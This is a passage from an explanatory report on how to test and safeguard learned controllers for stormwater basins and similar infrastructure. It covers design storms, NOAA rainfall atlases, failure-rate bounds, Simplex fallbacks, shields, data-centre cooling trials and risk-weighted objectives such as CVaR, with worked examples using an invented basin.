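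Someone would then have to choose the probability, which the old definition left unstated by using the word "maximum". Current estimates correspond very roughly to yearly chances between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million. The country has more than 16,000 high-hazard dams, and if each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceedance a year, the expected number would be 16,000 × 0.0001 = 1.6 exceedances a year. The committee estimated roughly two catastrophic failures a year, which it thought society would probably not accept.

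In the near term, the National Academies want better storm catalogues and a simple adjustment for temperature. In the longer term, they want to get the probabilities from large sets of simulations at a scale of a kilometre or less, which they expect to be possible within a decade. Small, short storms will be the hardest, which matters because half of the high-hazard dams drain less than 20 square kilometres. A federal law reproduced by FindLaw calls for a plan to update the estimates within six years of the report and at least every ten years after that, taking nonstationarity into account.

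### The state of the rainfall atlas

Ordinary drainage design depends on NOAA's Atlas 14, and many local regulations refer to it. The atlas assumes a stationary climate, and NOAA released it region by region between 2004 and 2024. Updates can change the design storms substantially. The 2018 update for Texas replaced estimates that in some cases used data more than 50 years old. It raised the 100-year, 24-hour rainfall around Austin by as much as 3 inches (76 mm), to as much as 13 inches (Insurance Journal, 2018). A controller that had passed with the old design storm would have had to be tested again with a much larger one.

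The successor, Atlas 15, will drop the stationary assumption. NOAA plans for Volume 1 to estimate present rainfall from measurements, including their trends, and for Volume 2 to multiply those estimates by factors from climate models to project rainfall as far as 2100. A pilot for Montana appeared in September 2024. *NOAA Atlas 15 Overview* (Smith, 2025), a set of slides about the pilot, reports differences from Atlas 14 of up to 20%. NOAA's questionnaire for public reviewers offers projections for warming levels from 1.5 to 5 °C, in steps of half a degree. A regulator could use these to set a test for a stated amount of warming without predicting when it will arrive.

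The climate volume was nearly cancelled in 2025. Work on it stopped after the commerce secretary ordered a review that spring, according to the Daily Herald's *NOAA was developing tool to help communities prepare for extreme rainfall*. Smith's slides from June describe a final atlas with only one volume. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Good news for engineers* (2025) dates the halt to 10 July, days after floods killed at least 135 people in Texas, and reports that work resumed about a week later. NOAA then confirmed that both volumes would go ahead, according to the Association of State Floodplain Managers' *After Brief Delay, NOAA’s Atlas 15 Project Moves Ahead*.

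NOAA had planned to release preliminary estimates for the 48 contiguous states at the beginning of 2026. In May, NOAA's *Hydrometeorological Design Studies Center Progress Report* (2026) gave September as the expected date. These estimates are for public review, and Atlas 14 remains the standard until NOAA publishes final ones.

The same progress report gives an example of how much an atlas depends on its raw data. During Hurricane Floyd in 1999, an observer in Murfreesboro, North Carolina, recorded 11.10 inches of rain for one day, but the digital archive listed 1.10. NOAA's staff found the error while searching for missing extremes. An engineer who had fitted a weather generator to that archive would have missed the same storm. A test from a public body is independent of the people who trained the policy, but it may rely on the same gauge records and contain the same errors.

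### Why a gate that reacts needs more than one storm

A pipe that can carry the 100-year storm can also carry a storm with less rain at every moment. Engineers can therefore size it for one severe storm and be fairly confident about milder ones. A learned policy adjusts the gate in response to what it observes, so passing a large storm is weaker evidence that it will handle smaller storms with a different shape.

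A hypothetical basin holds 100,000 cubic metres and starts with 20,000. Its policy releases 10,000 cubic metres an hour while water is flowing in, then shuts the gate so that sediment can settle. This rule is sensible if every training storm had a single burst of rain.

A storm that delivers 150,000 cubic metres steadily over ten hours raises the basin, in thousands, to 20 + 150 − 100 = 70, and the policy passes. Now suppose a smaller storm delivers 130,000 in two two-hour bursts, eight dry hours apart. The first burst raises the basin to 20 + 65 − 20 = 65. The gate stays shut during the dry hours, so the second burst raises the basin to 65 + 65 − 20 = 110, and it floods. A plain outlet with the same hourly release and no gate would have emptied the basin during the dry hours and kept the level from rising above 65.

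The test needs storms with early, late and double peaks, starting with the basin at different levels. Sending a second storm before the first has drained away tests whether the policy recovers in time. If the policy uses a forecast, the test should also include forecasts that are too low or too late. It should include sensor failures as well, since a storm can cut power to sensors or bury them in debris. A gauge stuck at its last reading may be worse than one that stops reporting, because the policy will keep acting on a plausible number.

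### Mapping where the policy fails

A pass or fail at one intensity leaves out how close the policy came to failing. The examiner can instead increase the rain until the basin floods, then repeat this for each combination of conditions. For the invented basin, these are the largest inflows it can take without flooding, in thousands of cubic metres:

| Water at the start | Policy, one ten-hour burst | Policy, two short bursts | Plain outlet, two short bursts |
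|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 140 | 220 |
| 20 | 180 | 120 | 200 |
| 50 | 150 | 90 | 140 |
| 80 | 120 | 60 | 80 |

The plain outlet would do exactly as well as the policy in the single-burst storm, so a test with that storm alone could not tell them apart. With two bursts, the policy does worse at every starting level, and an engineer can see from the table that this is because it retains water.

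A fuller map might combine six rainfall patterns, five starting levels, three kinds of forecast error and three sensor faults. Testing all 270 combinations at ten intensities each would take 2,700 simulations, which is feasible with a fast drainage model. The examiner should keep testing higher intensities after the first failure, because a learned policy may flood the basin at one intensity but not at a slightly higher one that causes it to open the gate earlier.

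Some policies fail a design storm because the basin is too small. *A Synthesis of Climate Change Impacts on Stormwater Management Systems* cautions that real-time control cannot change a system's built size. Rerunning each storm with the best possible gate settings, chosen with perfect knowledge of the rain, helps identify these cases. If the basin still floods, retraining cannot prevent it and the city needs more storage.

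Water planners call the next step decision scaling. They first find the conditions under which a system fails, then use climate evidence to estimate how probable those conditions are. Suppose a policy in the imaginary city fails when daily rain exceeds 190 mm. Rain that heavy occurs about once in 37 years under the original Gumbel distribution, once in 19 years after the 10% shift, once in 18 years with the heavier tail and no shift, and once in 12 years with both.

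The two sides in the stationarity dispute would disagree about which of these figures to use, but they could agree on the 190 mm. When Atlas 15 or a better climate model arrives, an engineer can recalculate the probabilities without testing the policy again. The calculation is harder when failure also depends on the starting level and the storm's shape, because the engineer then needs the probability of each combination. Heavy rain and a full basin tend to come in the same wet week, so multiplying their separate probabilities would underestimate the chance of getting both.

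### What a pass is worth

A designer can train a controller on any public test storm. The Ann Arbor controller was trained on only one storm, so passing a test on that storm would show little beyond successful training. Engineers have always sized pipes for the design storm too, but this does little harm because the extra capacity also helps in other storms. A policy, however, may learn when the test storm peaks and open the gate just in time for that peak.

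A team can select for the test without intending to, by adjusting its scoring rule and retraining until the policy passes. Suppose it trains 50 unsound policies, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing because its timing happens to suit the storm. The probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%, so a team that submits only its best attempt will usually pass.

Even a genuine pass does not establish the policy's probability of failure. A policy that handles the 100-year storm can still let the basin flood more often than once in 100 years if it fails in shorter cloudbursts or wet weeks. To estimate a failure rate, the examiner has to test the policy on storms drawn at random from a distribution.

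If the policy fails in a fraction p of all storms, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. Failure rates that would make a clean result less than 5% likely can be ruled out with 95% confidence. The boundary is where

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Passing 300 storms without a failure puts the failure rate below about 1%. If each draw is the worst storm of a simulated year, and the starting conditions are also drawn at random, this is roughly the failure rate per year. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the least demanding level for dams, takes about 30,000 draws without a failure. Hundreds of runs restarted from the same simulated event would not count as hundreds of independent storms.

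The bound applies only to the distribution that supplied the storms. Suppose a policy in the imaginary city fails whenever daily rain exceeds 240 mm. Under the Gumbel distribution, this happens in 0.37% of years, so the policy has about a one-in-three chance of passing all 300 storms. If it passes, the examiner would correctly put the failure rate for that distribution below 1%. But if the real distribution has the heavier tail, the policy fails in 1.7% of years. In that case, drawing 30,000 storms from the Gumbel distribution would almost certainly expose the weakness above 240 mm, but would still underestimate how often the policy fails.

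### Secret storms and long simulations

Defenders of design storms can answer the charge of tuning by proposing that the regulator keep some of the storms secret. The regulator would draw a new set for each round of approvals, test every candidate on it, and publish it afterwards. This makes the test less open, and the National Academies list transparency and reproducibility among the principles for rainfall estimates. The regulator can preserve most of both by publishing in advance the procedure that generates the storms and withholding only the particular draws. Designers can then train on similar storms, as a city would want.

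If a team learns which secret storm its policy failed and retrains the policy in response, the 3/n bound no longer holds for that set of storms. The regulator therefore needs to use new storms for each attempt or limit the number of attempts per team.

Another objection to design storms is that each arrives alone, at a basin in some standard state. Continuous simulation addresses this by running the policy through many years of hourly rain without resetting anything. Double bursts and half-full basins then occur as often as the rainfall series produces them, and the examiner can count the floods per year. However, forty measured years with no flood only put an upper bound of about 7% on the yearly failure rate. A stronger result requires thousands of synthetic years, whose extremes may be wrong for the same reasons as those of synthetic training storms.

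The fixed storm is still needed alongside both remedies because it is the easiest test to repeat and the hardest to dispute. A sensible approval process would first use it to reject bad policies with little computation, then use secret random storms to bound the failure rate under several distributions. After approval, an operator can use the failure map to identify the combinations of stored water and forecast rain at which the policy should no longer control the gate.

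## Handing over to a conservative fallback

Synthetic storms and design storms both depend on somebody choosing the right storms in advance, and some engineers doubt that anyone can. A generator may produce a million storms and still omit one that arrives just after a pump has failed. These engineers would rather limit what a learned policy may do, and give control of the gate to a simpler fallback when conditions go outside the range in which the policy was tested.

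In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) describe putting a learned controller in charge of cooling at two commercial sites. The facility managers could easily tell whether a given situation broke a constraint, but found it very hard to list every constraint in advance. The list grew to 59 limits on the controller's actions and 24 on the resulting conditions, and some of the limits conflicted. It would be harder still to list every constraint for a city's drains in an unprecedented storm.

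### A simple controller in reserve

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes the Simplex architecture as a high-performance controller, a high-assurance controller and a decision module. For a drainage basin, the learned policy would be the high-performance controller. The high-assurance controller would be a rule simple enough for engineers to verify, such as opening the gate fully and leaving it open.

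Before each action, the decision module uses the current water level and the gate opening that the policy proposes to calculate how high the water could rise before the next decision. It then checks whether the simple rule could still prevent a flood from that level. If it could, the gate follows the policy; otherwise, the simple rule takes control.

This safety argument does not require verifying the learned policy. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that engineers can therefore change the main controller without repeating the safety analysis. That suits a policy that is retrained as the climate changes, and especially one like the Danish sea-gate controller, which is replaced every six hours.

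Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue from May 2016, in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn and the F-16 dived from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic backup levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Although the backup worked without information about why the pilot had stopped flying, it needed a good model of how the aircraft moves. Engineers had that model, but they know much less about how the next record storm will behave.

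The designer also has to decide when to return control to the learned controller. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes the traditional Simplex design as never doing so. Its own version returns control to the learned controller and retrains it on the mistakes that caused the switch. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish latched systems, which keep the backup in control until a stated release condition holds, from unlatched ones, which return control as soon as the system is safe again. A latched system seems wiser for a basin, because an unlatched one might return control during a lull between two bursts of the same storm.

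### The recoverable region

A state is admissible if it breaks no safety limit, so for a basin any level below the rim is admissible. A state is recoverable if the fallback can keep the system within its limits from then on. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the recoverable region this way. The recoverable region is usually smaller than the admissible one because physical systems take time to respond. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can no longer brake in time.

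The invented basin that flooded in the two-burst storm holds 100,000 cubic metres and can release 10,000 an hour. Its fallback is a fully open gate, and its safe state is an empty basin. Suppose the worst inflow the designer allows for is 35,000 cubic metres an hour for two hours, followed by enough dry weather to drain the basin. If V is the stored water at the start of the storm, in thousands of cubic metres, the fallback prevents a flood when

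V + 2 × (35 − 10) ≤ 100, which gives V ≤ 50

So the basin can be at the edge of the recoverable region while still half empty. A trigger at 90 would come far too late, because at the worst inflow a basin that full would overflow in 24 minutes even with the gate fully open.

Switching at 50 is also too late if the controller makes only one decision an hour. The policy may shut the gate just as the storm begins, and the fallback then cannot act for an hour. The basin gains 35 in the first hour and 25 in the second, so

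V + 35 + 25 ≤ 100, which gives V ≤ 40

The difference of 10 is the release lost during the hour of delay. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* mentions a common, more cautious method, which is to shrink the region by the largest change possible in one time step. Here that would subtract 35 from 50 and leave a limit of 15.

With the limit at 40, the two-burst storm no longer floods the basin. The level passes 40 during the first burst and peaks at 65, the fallback empties the basin in the dry hours, and the second burst raises the level to 45. To get this protection, the designer had to choose a worst inflow but did not need to think of a double burst.

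### Shields

Simplex replaces the whole policy. The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) instead removes the actions that would violate a safety specification at each step, and the policy chooses among the rest.

In the invented basin, a gate opening that releases r thousand cubic metres over the next hour is safe if

V + (35 − r) + (35 − 10) ≤ 100, which gives r ≥ V − 40

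Below 40, the policy may choose any opening. At 45 the gate must be at least half open, and at 50 fully open. Above 50 no opening passes the test, so the designer must specify a default action, which here is also to open the gate fully. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) includes such a default and warns that this use of a shield assumes the shield is accurate.

Goorden, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Safe and Optimal Control Strategies for Storm Water Detention Ponds*, applied the idea to a simulation of a real pond south of Aarhus in Denmark. They took five showers from September 2019 and let the intensity and timing of each vary by 10%. Their software first computed which valve settings could not lead to an overflow for any rain within those bounds. Reinforcement learning then selected among these settings to let as much sediment settle as possible.

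The pond overflows at 300 cm above its permanent level. When the water started at 100 cm, the pond overflowed in one of ten simulated runs with the existing fixed outlet. The new controller prevented this by keeping the water lower, which made its sedimentation score 22% worse. When the water started at the permanent level, the controller improved the score by 18%. When it started at 150 cm, half the pond's usable depth, the software reported that no safe strategy existed. Goorden and colleagues suggest using that result as a flood warning, so that the operator can open the outlet fully or take measures downstream.

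Their guarantee requires certainty within the model, but other shields allow a small risk. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020) blocks an action if its probability of causing a violation is too high compared with that of the safest action, and calculates these probabilities between decisions. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 in a small simulated world where the agent had to avoid lava. A threshold that looks strict for one decision may be too loose for a gate controlled every hour. If every hourly decision in a year carried an independent 0.001 chance of a flood, at least one flood would be almost certain, because the chance of having none would be 0.999⁸⁷⁶⁰, or about 0.0002.

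### What sets off the switch

A trigger based on the recoverable region responds to danger. Other triggers respond to unfamiliar conditions, which may or may not be dangerous.

Input limits are a simple way to trigger the fallback. The operator records the range of each input during training and testing, and the fallback takes over when a reading falls outside that range. These limits miss unfamiliar combinations of inputs. For example, a full basin and a cloudburst may each be within range even though no training storm included both.

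Novelty detection flags combinations of inputs that are unlike the training examples or likely to mislead the controller. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) demonstrates this with a simulated aircraft that steers along a runway by camera. When a detector flags an image, the aircraft either steers by satellite positioning or slows down, and it stops if the warnings continue. A drainage controller could similarly switch to a second gauge or a fixed gate setting.

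Ensemble disagreement uses several networks trained from different random starting points. They tend to agree where they had plenty of data and to diverge elsewhere. Luo and colleagues trained ten. For each possible action, they took the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the ten predictions of a quantity such as water temperature, and kept the action only if

μ + α · σ ≤ u

where u is the permitted limit and they set α to 1. With a limit of 45 °F and a mean prediction of 44 °F, an action would pass if the standard deviation were 0.5 °F and fail if it were 1.5 °F. Here disagreement first narrows the choice of actions, and the fallback takes over if none remain.

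A weather forecast can trigger the switch to a fallback before any rain falls. In their 2026 system that reads official warnings, Tian and colleagues instead used a forecast to switch from the existing pump rules to a language model's advice. The rules run the network until an hour before the predicted rain, after which the model's advice takes effect only if rainfall is increasing or the water is already high. So the AI takes over for the storm, when supporters of a conservative fallback want simple rules in control.

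Operators can also set limits on where and when the policy may run. Developers of self-driving vehicles call such limits the operational design domain. For a basin, operators could base them on the failure map from the design-storm tests.

### Five agents and a simulator

An earlier scheme with the same lead author as the warning-reading system checks learned controllers against one another. In *Combined Sewer Overflow and Flooding Mitigation Through a Reliable Real-Time Control*, Tian, Liao and colleagues (2022) trained five controllers, or agents, each with a different form of reinforcement learning, to control a drainage network in eastern China where heavy rain can make the sewers overflow.

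A single agent's output fluctuated, and its effects on the network were uncertain. A scheme called Voting therefore combines multiple agents with an independent safety system, a hydraulic model that forecasts the consequences of their proposed actions. It uses model predictive control to compare these forecasts and select a course of action, and can choose again as the storm develops.

In simulation, all five agents reduced flooding and sewer overflow, though by different amounts. Voting among the agents led to more reliable decisions than any single agent made, and the agents remained fairly robust when the rainfall changed or their inputs were imperfect. A preprint of the work, *Combined Sewer Overflow and flooding Reduction through a Safe Real-Time Control*, also reports that a new training method improved the agents' performance by up to 28%.

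Choosing among a few proposals needs much less computing than searching all possible pump settings, because simulating five proposals requires only five runs. In the 2026 comparison, full model predictive control with no limit on its search took more than 1,000 seconds for each decision, but the pumps needed a decision every 600 seconds.

Unlike the Simplex architecture, however, voting has no verified backup. If the five agents trained on similar rain, they may all propose poor actions in an unfamiliar storm, and the scheme can then choose only the least bad action. The hydraulic model can reveal a mistake that all five share if its rainfall forecast is right.

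### Cooling data centres

Google gave an AI system direct control of the cooling in several of its data centres by 2018. Cooling depends on the weather outside, and a failure can overheat the servers. Gamble and Gao explain in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018) that the system takes readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks then predict how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature. The system discards actions it has low confidence in. Among the remaining actions that satisfy the safety constraints, it picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use.

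The system then checks the action against a list of constraints from the operators, and the data centre's local controls separately check it against their own. If the AI violates a constraint, the plant moves smoothly to a neutral state. Conventional rules are available as a backup, and operators can take over at any time. The gain in energy efficiency rose from 12% at launch to about 30% after nine months. Google kept the system within a narrow operating range and accepted smaller savings than it might otherwise have had.

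*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's controller as confirmed reinforcement learning, because no public primary source shows that it was not predictive control. Luo and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane, describe their reinforcement-learning algorithm as similar to Google's. The label matters little for safety, because in both cases networks fitted to past data choose the actions.

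Luo and colleagues alternated daily between the learned controller and Trane's existing rules for about three months at their two sites, a university and a building with shops and flats. The learned controller reduced energy use by 9% and 13%. If it broke a constraint by more than a tolerable amount or found no permitted action, the rules took over, and a person had to flip a switch to restore the learned controller.

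The savings were smaller in hot weather and under heavy load, probably because equipment running near its maximum capacity leaves the controller few choices. This supports using a fallback for cooling, since handing over in a heatwave would lose little of the savings. But the trials took place mostly between the hot and cold seasons, so they are weak evidence about record heat.

Newer systems have also reached working data centres. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites savings of 14 to 21% from a controller that learned from a production centre's past data. But *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployment. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that operators of critical infrastructure are reluctant to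 trust opaque controllers.

*LC-Opt* (2025) proposes introducing a controller for a supercomputer's cooling in stages. Engineers first develop safety limits in simulation. The controller then runs in shadow mode, where it receives live data and logs its decisions without carrying them out. Next, it controls a non-critical part of the plant under supervision. Shadow mode would also suit a drainage gate, though a year of it would probably include no extreme storm.

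### Will the trigger work in an unfamiliar storm?

A conservative fallback is justified only if the trigger works in an unfamiliar storm, there is enough time to switch, and the fallback itself is valid in that storm.

Critics object that a novelty detector fitted to the training record has the same blind spots as the policy. Ten networks trained on light rain can agree on the same wrong answer for heavy rain. Sensors are another weakness. Luo and colleagues found some whose readings had drifted, jumped or stuck at one value even in ordinary operation.

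Supporters can reply that a trigger based on the recoverable region needs only the water level, so it does not have to recognise a new kind of storm. A second gauge can confirm the level, and the operator can also treat a missing or frozen reading as a reason to switch to the fallback. This answers much of the objection for a basin, where one measurement captures most of the danger, but less of it for a power grid with thousands of components.

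But the worst inflow remains an assumption. The guarantee for the Danish pond covers only rain within 10% of the forecast, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee becomes invalid when the real system differs significantly from its model. If the worst inflow in the invented basin were 20% higher, at 42,000 cubic metres an hour, the basin could start at the old limit of 40, reach 40 + 42 + 32 = 114 and flood. The correct limit would be 26. At 55,000 an hour, the limit would fall to zero and the policy could never take control.

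The designer therefore still needs to know something about the tail of the distribution, but only one upper bound on the inflow rather than the probability of every storm. Overestimating that bound makes the policy less useful but no less safe. How many false alarms to accept still depends on how often severe storms occur.

### Is there time to switch?

The calculation is quick. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) tested a Simplex system for mobile robots. Its decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst. The physical response is much slower. The invented basin needs six hours to release 60,000 cubic metres, whereas a robotaxi can stop in seconds, though not always in a safe place.

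A correctly drawn recoverable region already includes this delay, as the limits of 50 and 40 showed. The decision module can also simulate the fallback from the current state at every step, using new forecasts. Hobbs and colleagues note that such predictions may become more sensitive to noise over longer horizons, and a slow system such as a large reservoir needs long predictions. Switching earlier because of a forecast gains time only if the forecast is right about a storm larger than any on record.

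### A fallback can be worse than the policy

A simple rule is easier to verify than a learned policy, but it may perform worse in a severe storm. In the 2026 simulations by Tian and colleagues, the existing pump rules let 207,700 cubic metres flood or overflow in the worst of the ten rainfall events, compared with 64,200 under the AI system. Returning to the rules for that storm would have more than tripled the volume, because they start the pumps only after the storage tanks have filled to a set level. The AI system prevented the largest volume of flooding and overflow in the heaviest event, whereas the learned controller for cooling offered the least benefit under heavy load.

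One option is to choose a better fallback. Model predictive control reduced the volume in the same event to 34,200 cubic metres, though with perfect rainfall forecasts and complete knowledge of the network. Such controllers are hard to verify in advance, but Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, prove that checks during operation can replace that verification. In one of their simulations, neural network controllers prevented collisions between F-16s despite sometimes issuing unsafe commands. Jäger and colleagues keep several verified backups and switch between them as the situation changes, which lets the learned controller operate over a wider range.

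Both methods still depend on a model of the system they control. If the storm cuts the power to the pumps, a plan that cannot work will still pass a check based on working pumps. The best fallback for a power cut may be mechanical, such as a gate that falls open under its own weight or a spillway with no gate. A fallback that is safe for one basin can also be dangerous for a city, since opening every gate at once may cause the river below to flood.

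## How much should a rare storm count?

Two engineers can agree on every storm in a training set and its probability, and still want different policies. One may want the lowest average cost over many years, while the other would accept a higher average to limit the damage in the worst year. Synthetic storms, design storms and fallbacks differ in how much weight they give to rare storms, as well as in where the storms come from. A small invented basin, simple enough to work out by hand, separates the two questions.

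### One basin and forty storms

The basin holds 40 units of water. Before the year's largest storm, the operator chooses S, the amount of water to keep. The storm then brings a volume V, the gate stays shut, and whatever does not fit spills into the streets:

overflow = max(0, S + V − 40)

Each unit kept is worth 1, because the city can use it in dry weather, and each unit of overflow costs 100. The cost for the year is

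C(S, V) = 100 × max(0, S + V − 40) − S

where a negative cost is a gain. The operator has records of forty yearly storms. The largest had a volume of 25 and occurred once.

The expected cost is the average over all storms, weighted by their probabilities pᵢ:

expected cost = Σ pᵢ · C(S, Vᵢ)

With the forty records, each pᵢ is 1/40. Every recorded storm fits up to S = 15, so each extra unit kept gains 1. Above 15, an extra unit still gains 1 but spills in one year out of 40, which adds 100/40 = 2.5 to the expected cost. The expected cost is therefore lowest at S = 15.

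Now suppose a generator adds a synthetic storm of 35 with a yearly probability of 0.5%, and the other probabilities shrink slightly. This storm causes an overflow whenever S is above 5. Between 5 and 15, each extra unit kept gains 1 and costs only 0.005 × 100 = 0.5 on average, so S stays at 15. A controller trained on this storm would learn to let 10 units overflow, at a cost of 1,000, because preventing the overflow costs more on average than it saves.

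The answer changes once the storm's yearly probability passes 1%. In the imaginary city with Gumbel rainfall, the 10% climate shift raises the yearly chance of the old 200-year storm from 0.5% to about 1.2%. That would bring S down to 5 even for an engineer who cares only about the average.

### Averaging over the worst years

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost in the worst fraction α of cases. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, showed that one can calculate it as

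CVaR_α = min over z of [ z + (1/α) · E max(0, C − z) ]

where E is the expected value. The best z is the cost at which the worst fraction begins, and a computer can search for z and the policy together. That paper assumed a smooth distribution of costs. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, covered lists of scenarios like the basin's, where the cutoff can fall partway through a group of years with the same cost.

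Take the worst 1% of years. The storm of 35 makes up half of it, and years without overflow make up the rest. For S between 5 and 15,

CVaR = ½ × [100(S − 5) − S] + ½ × (−S) = 49S − 250

This rises by 49 for each extra unit kept. Below 5 nothing overflows and keeping more water only helps, so the minimum is at S = 5. The same happens with worst fractions larger than 1%, because overflow from an extra unit adds 100 × 0.005/α to the tail average, which is more than 1 for any α below 50%. An engineer who averages over the worst third of years would also keep only 5.

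Adversarial training minimises the largest cost over a set of permitted storms, regardless of their probabilities. If the largest storm in the set is 35, S is again 5. A design storm of 35 gives the same limit, because the basin passes only if S + 35 ≤ 40.

| Objective | S from the records alone | S with the storm of 35 added | Overflow in a storm of 35 | Overflow in a storm of 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
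| Lowest expected cost | 15 | 15 | 10 | 20 |
| Lowest average in the worst 1% | 15 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Lowest worst case among listed storms | 15 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Must pass a design storm of 35 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |

(The overflows are for the policies in the third column.)

Extra weight on the tail can account for a storm only if the storm is on the list, and in this example the objective must also give it enough weight to change the result. A design storm meets both requirements, which is probably why engineers who use one seldom have to discuss the weight. The design storm still implies a weight, though. Requiring S ≤ 5 gives up 10 a year in water to avoid an average loss of 5, which makes sense on average only if overflow really costs at least 200 a unit.

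None of these policies can hold a storm of 45, because even an empty basin would overflow by 5. Chapman (2021) argues in *CVaR-based Safety Analysis in the Infinite Time Horizon Setting* that the size of an overflow still matters when heavy rain makes some overflow inevitable. A pass-or-fail test would treat overflows of 5 and 20 alike, but CVaR and the worst-case objective would not.

### When the probabilities are in doubt

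The 0.5% came from a generator and could easily be wrong. A distributionally robust objective replaces the single distribution with a set 𝒫 of plausible ones, called an ambiguity set, and minimises the expected cost under the worst of them:

min over S of [ max over P in 𝒫 of E_P C(S, V) ]

If an engineer thinks the chance of a storm of 35 is between 0.2% and 2%, the worst distribution gives it a 2% chance. Each extra unit kept above 5 then loses 2 and gains 1, so S is 5. If the top of the range is below 1%, S stays at 15. The engineer no longer has to choose a single probability but must still set an upper limit on it.

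CVaR is a special case. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) expresses it as a worst case over reweighted probabilities, in which no scenario's probability may grow by more than a factor of 1/α. With α at 1%, the probability of the storm of 35 can rise from 0.5% to 50%, which is its weight in the tail average above.

A robust objective can also fail to make the policy any more cautious. Researchers often define the ambiguity set with the Wasserstein distance, which multiplies the amount of probability moved by how far it moves. Shifting 1% of probability from a storm of 25 to one of 35 gives a distance of 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a 2024 survey, gives the worst expected cost within a radius r as the ordinary expected cost plus r times the steepest slope of the cost. In the basin, this adds 100r to the expected cost at every S,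 so the best S is still 15 however large r is. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) describes the same effect for a class of stocking problems.

This happens because the worst distribution puts a tiny probability on a storm so large that ten more units of empty space hardly help. If the engineer caps storms at 35 and starts from the forty records, any radius above 0.1 brings S down to 5. The result depends mostly on the cap, which someone has to choose, much as they would choose a design storm.

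### When to act on a warning

With a fallback, the operator can keep 15 in most years and drain the basin to 0 on a warning. Draining gives up water worth 15. If a storm of 35 follows, it prevents damage worth 1,000. Let w be the chance that such a storm follows a warning. Draining pays when

1,000 × w > 15, which gives w > 1.5%

So the operator should accept about 66 false alarms for each real storm. Draining only to 5 would still make room for a storm of 35 and would lower the threshold to 10/1,000, or 1%. The last five units are worth releasing only to prepare for a larger storm.

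Suppose warnings come in 5% of years and precede every storm of 35. The chance of the storm after a warning is then 10%, well above the threshold. The fallback's average yearly cost is −15 + 0.05 × 15 = −14.25, compared with −10 for always keeping 15 and about −5 for always keeping 5. If the warnings miss one such storm in five, the fallback's cost rises by 1 but is still the lowest of the three.

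All this assumes that the basin can empty in time. If only 6 of the 15 units can drain before the storm, 9 remain and the storm of 35 overflows by 4, at a cost of 400. An operator who wants no overflow in that storm can keep at most 11 units, even with perfect warnings, which is 4 fewer every year because of the slow outlet.

Delaney (2019) describes a release rule of this kind for Lake Mendocino, a reservoir in northern California. An ensemble of forecasts predicts the lake's level over the next 15 days, assuming no release. The rule calculates the share of forecasts in which the lake exceeds a storage threshold, then releases enough water to bring that share down to a stated risk tolerance. This makes the weight on a rare flood an explicit number, although the rule as described accounts only for the share of forecasts that exceed the threshold, not by how much they exceed it.

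### The cost of caution in ordinary years

Keeping 5 units in the basin instead of 15 gives up 10 units of water every year. Over 25 years, the chance that no storm of 35 arrives is 0.995²⁵, or 88%. An operator who keeps the basin low throughout will therefore most likely lose 250 units of water without preventing a flood. That experience would not prove the caution excessive, though the operator could easily conclude that it did.

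Lake Mendocino shows how much extra water forecast-based operation can store. Under the old manual, operators had to release water from the flood-control space whatever the forecast. UC San Diego's *New forecast informed decision making tool implemented at Lake Mendocino* reports that the revised manual changed the flood-control rules for the first time in the dam's 66-year history. In April 2026 the lake held 84,000 acre-feet. A water official told The Ukiah Daily Journal that it would have held less than 68,000 without forecast-based operation (*Less rain, more storage*, 2026). The difference is about 20 million cubic metres, nearly a fifth of the water in the lake. Operators keep full control under the new rules, according to USACE's *Coyote Valley Dam Lake Mendocino Water Control Manual Update* (2025). One dry spring shows the benefit of storing more water, but the manual's effect on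 flood risk will take much longer to observe.

### Who should choose the weight?

Brazil reviews such a weight every year. Its grid depends heavily on hydropower, and planning models decide how much water to save and how much fuel to burn in thermal power plants. The models originally minimised expected cost, as CT PMO/PLD's *Avaliação do nível de aversão ao risco nos modelos computacionais* (2026) explains. (CT PMO/PLD is a technical committee of the grid operator and the electricity trading chamber.) In persistently dry years this could leave reservoirs too low, so that operators had to run expensive thermal plants as an emergency measure. Since 2013 the models have instead minimised

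(1 − λ) × expected cost + λ × CVaR_α

The current setting, written (15,40), averages over the worst 15% of scenarios and gives that average a weight λ of 40%. Applied to the basin, it would raise the effective probability of the storm of 35 from 0.5% to

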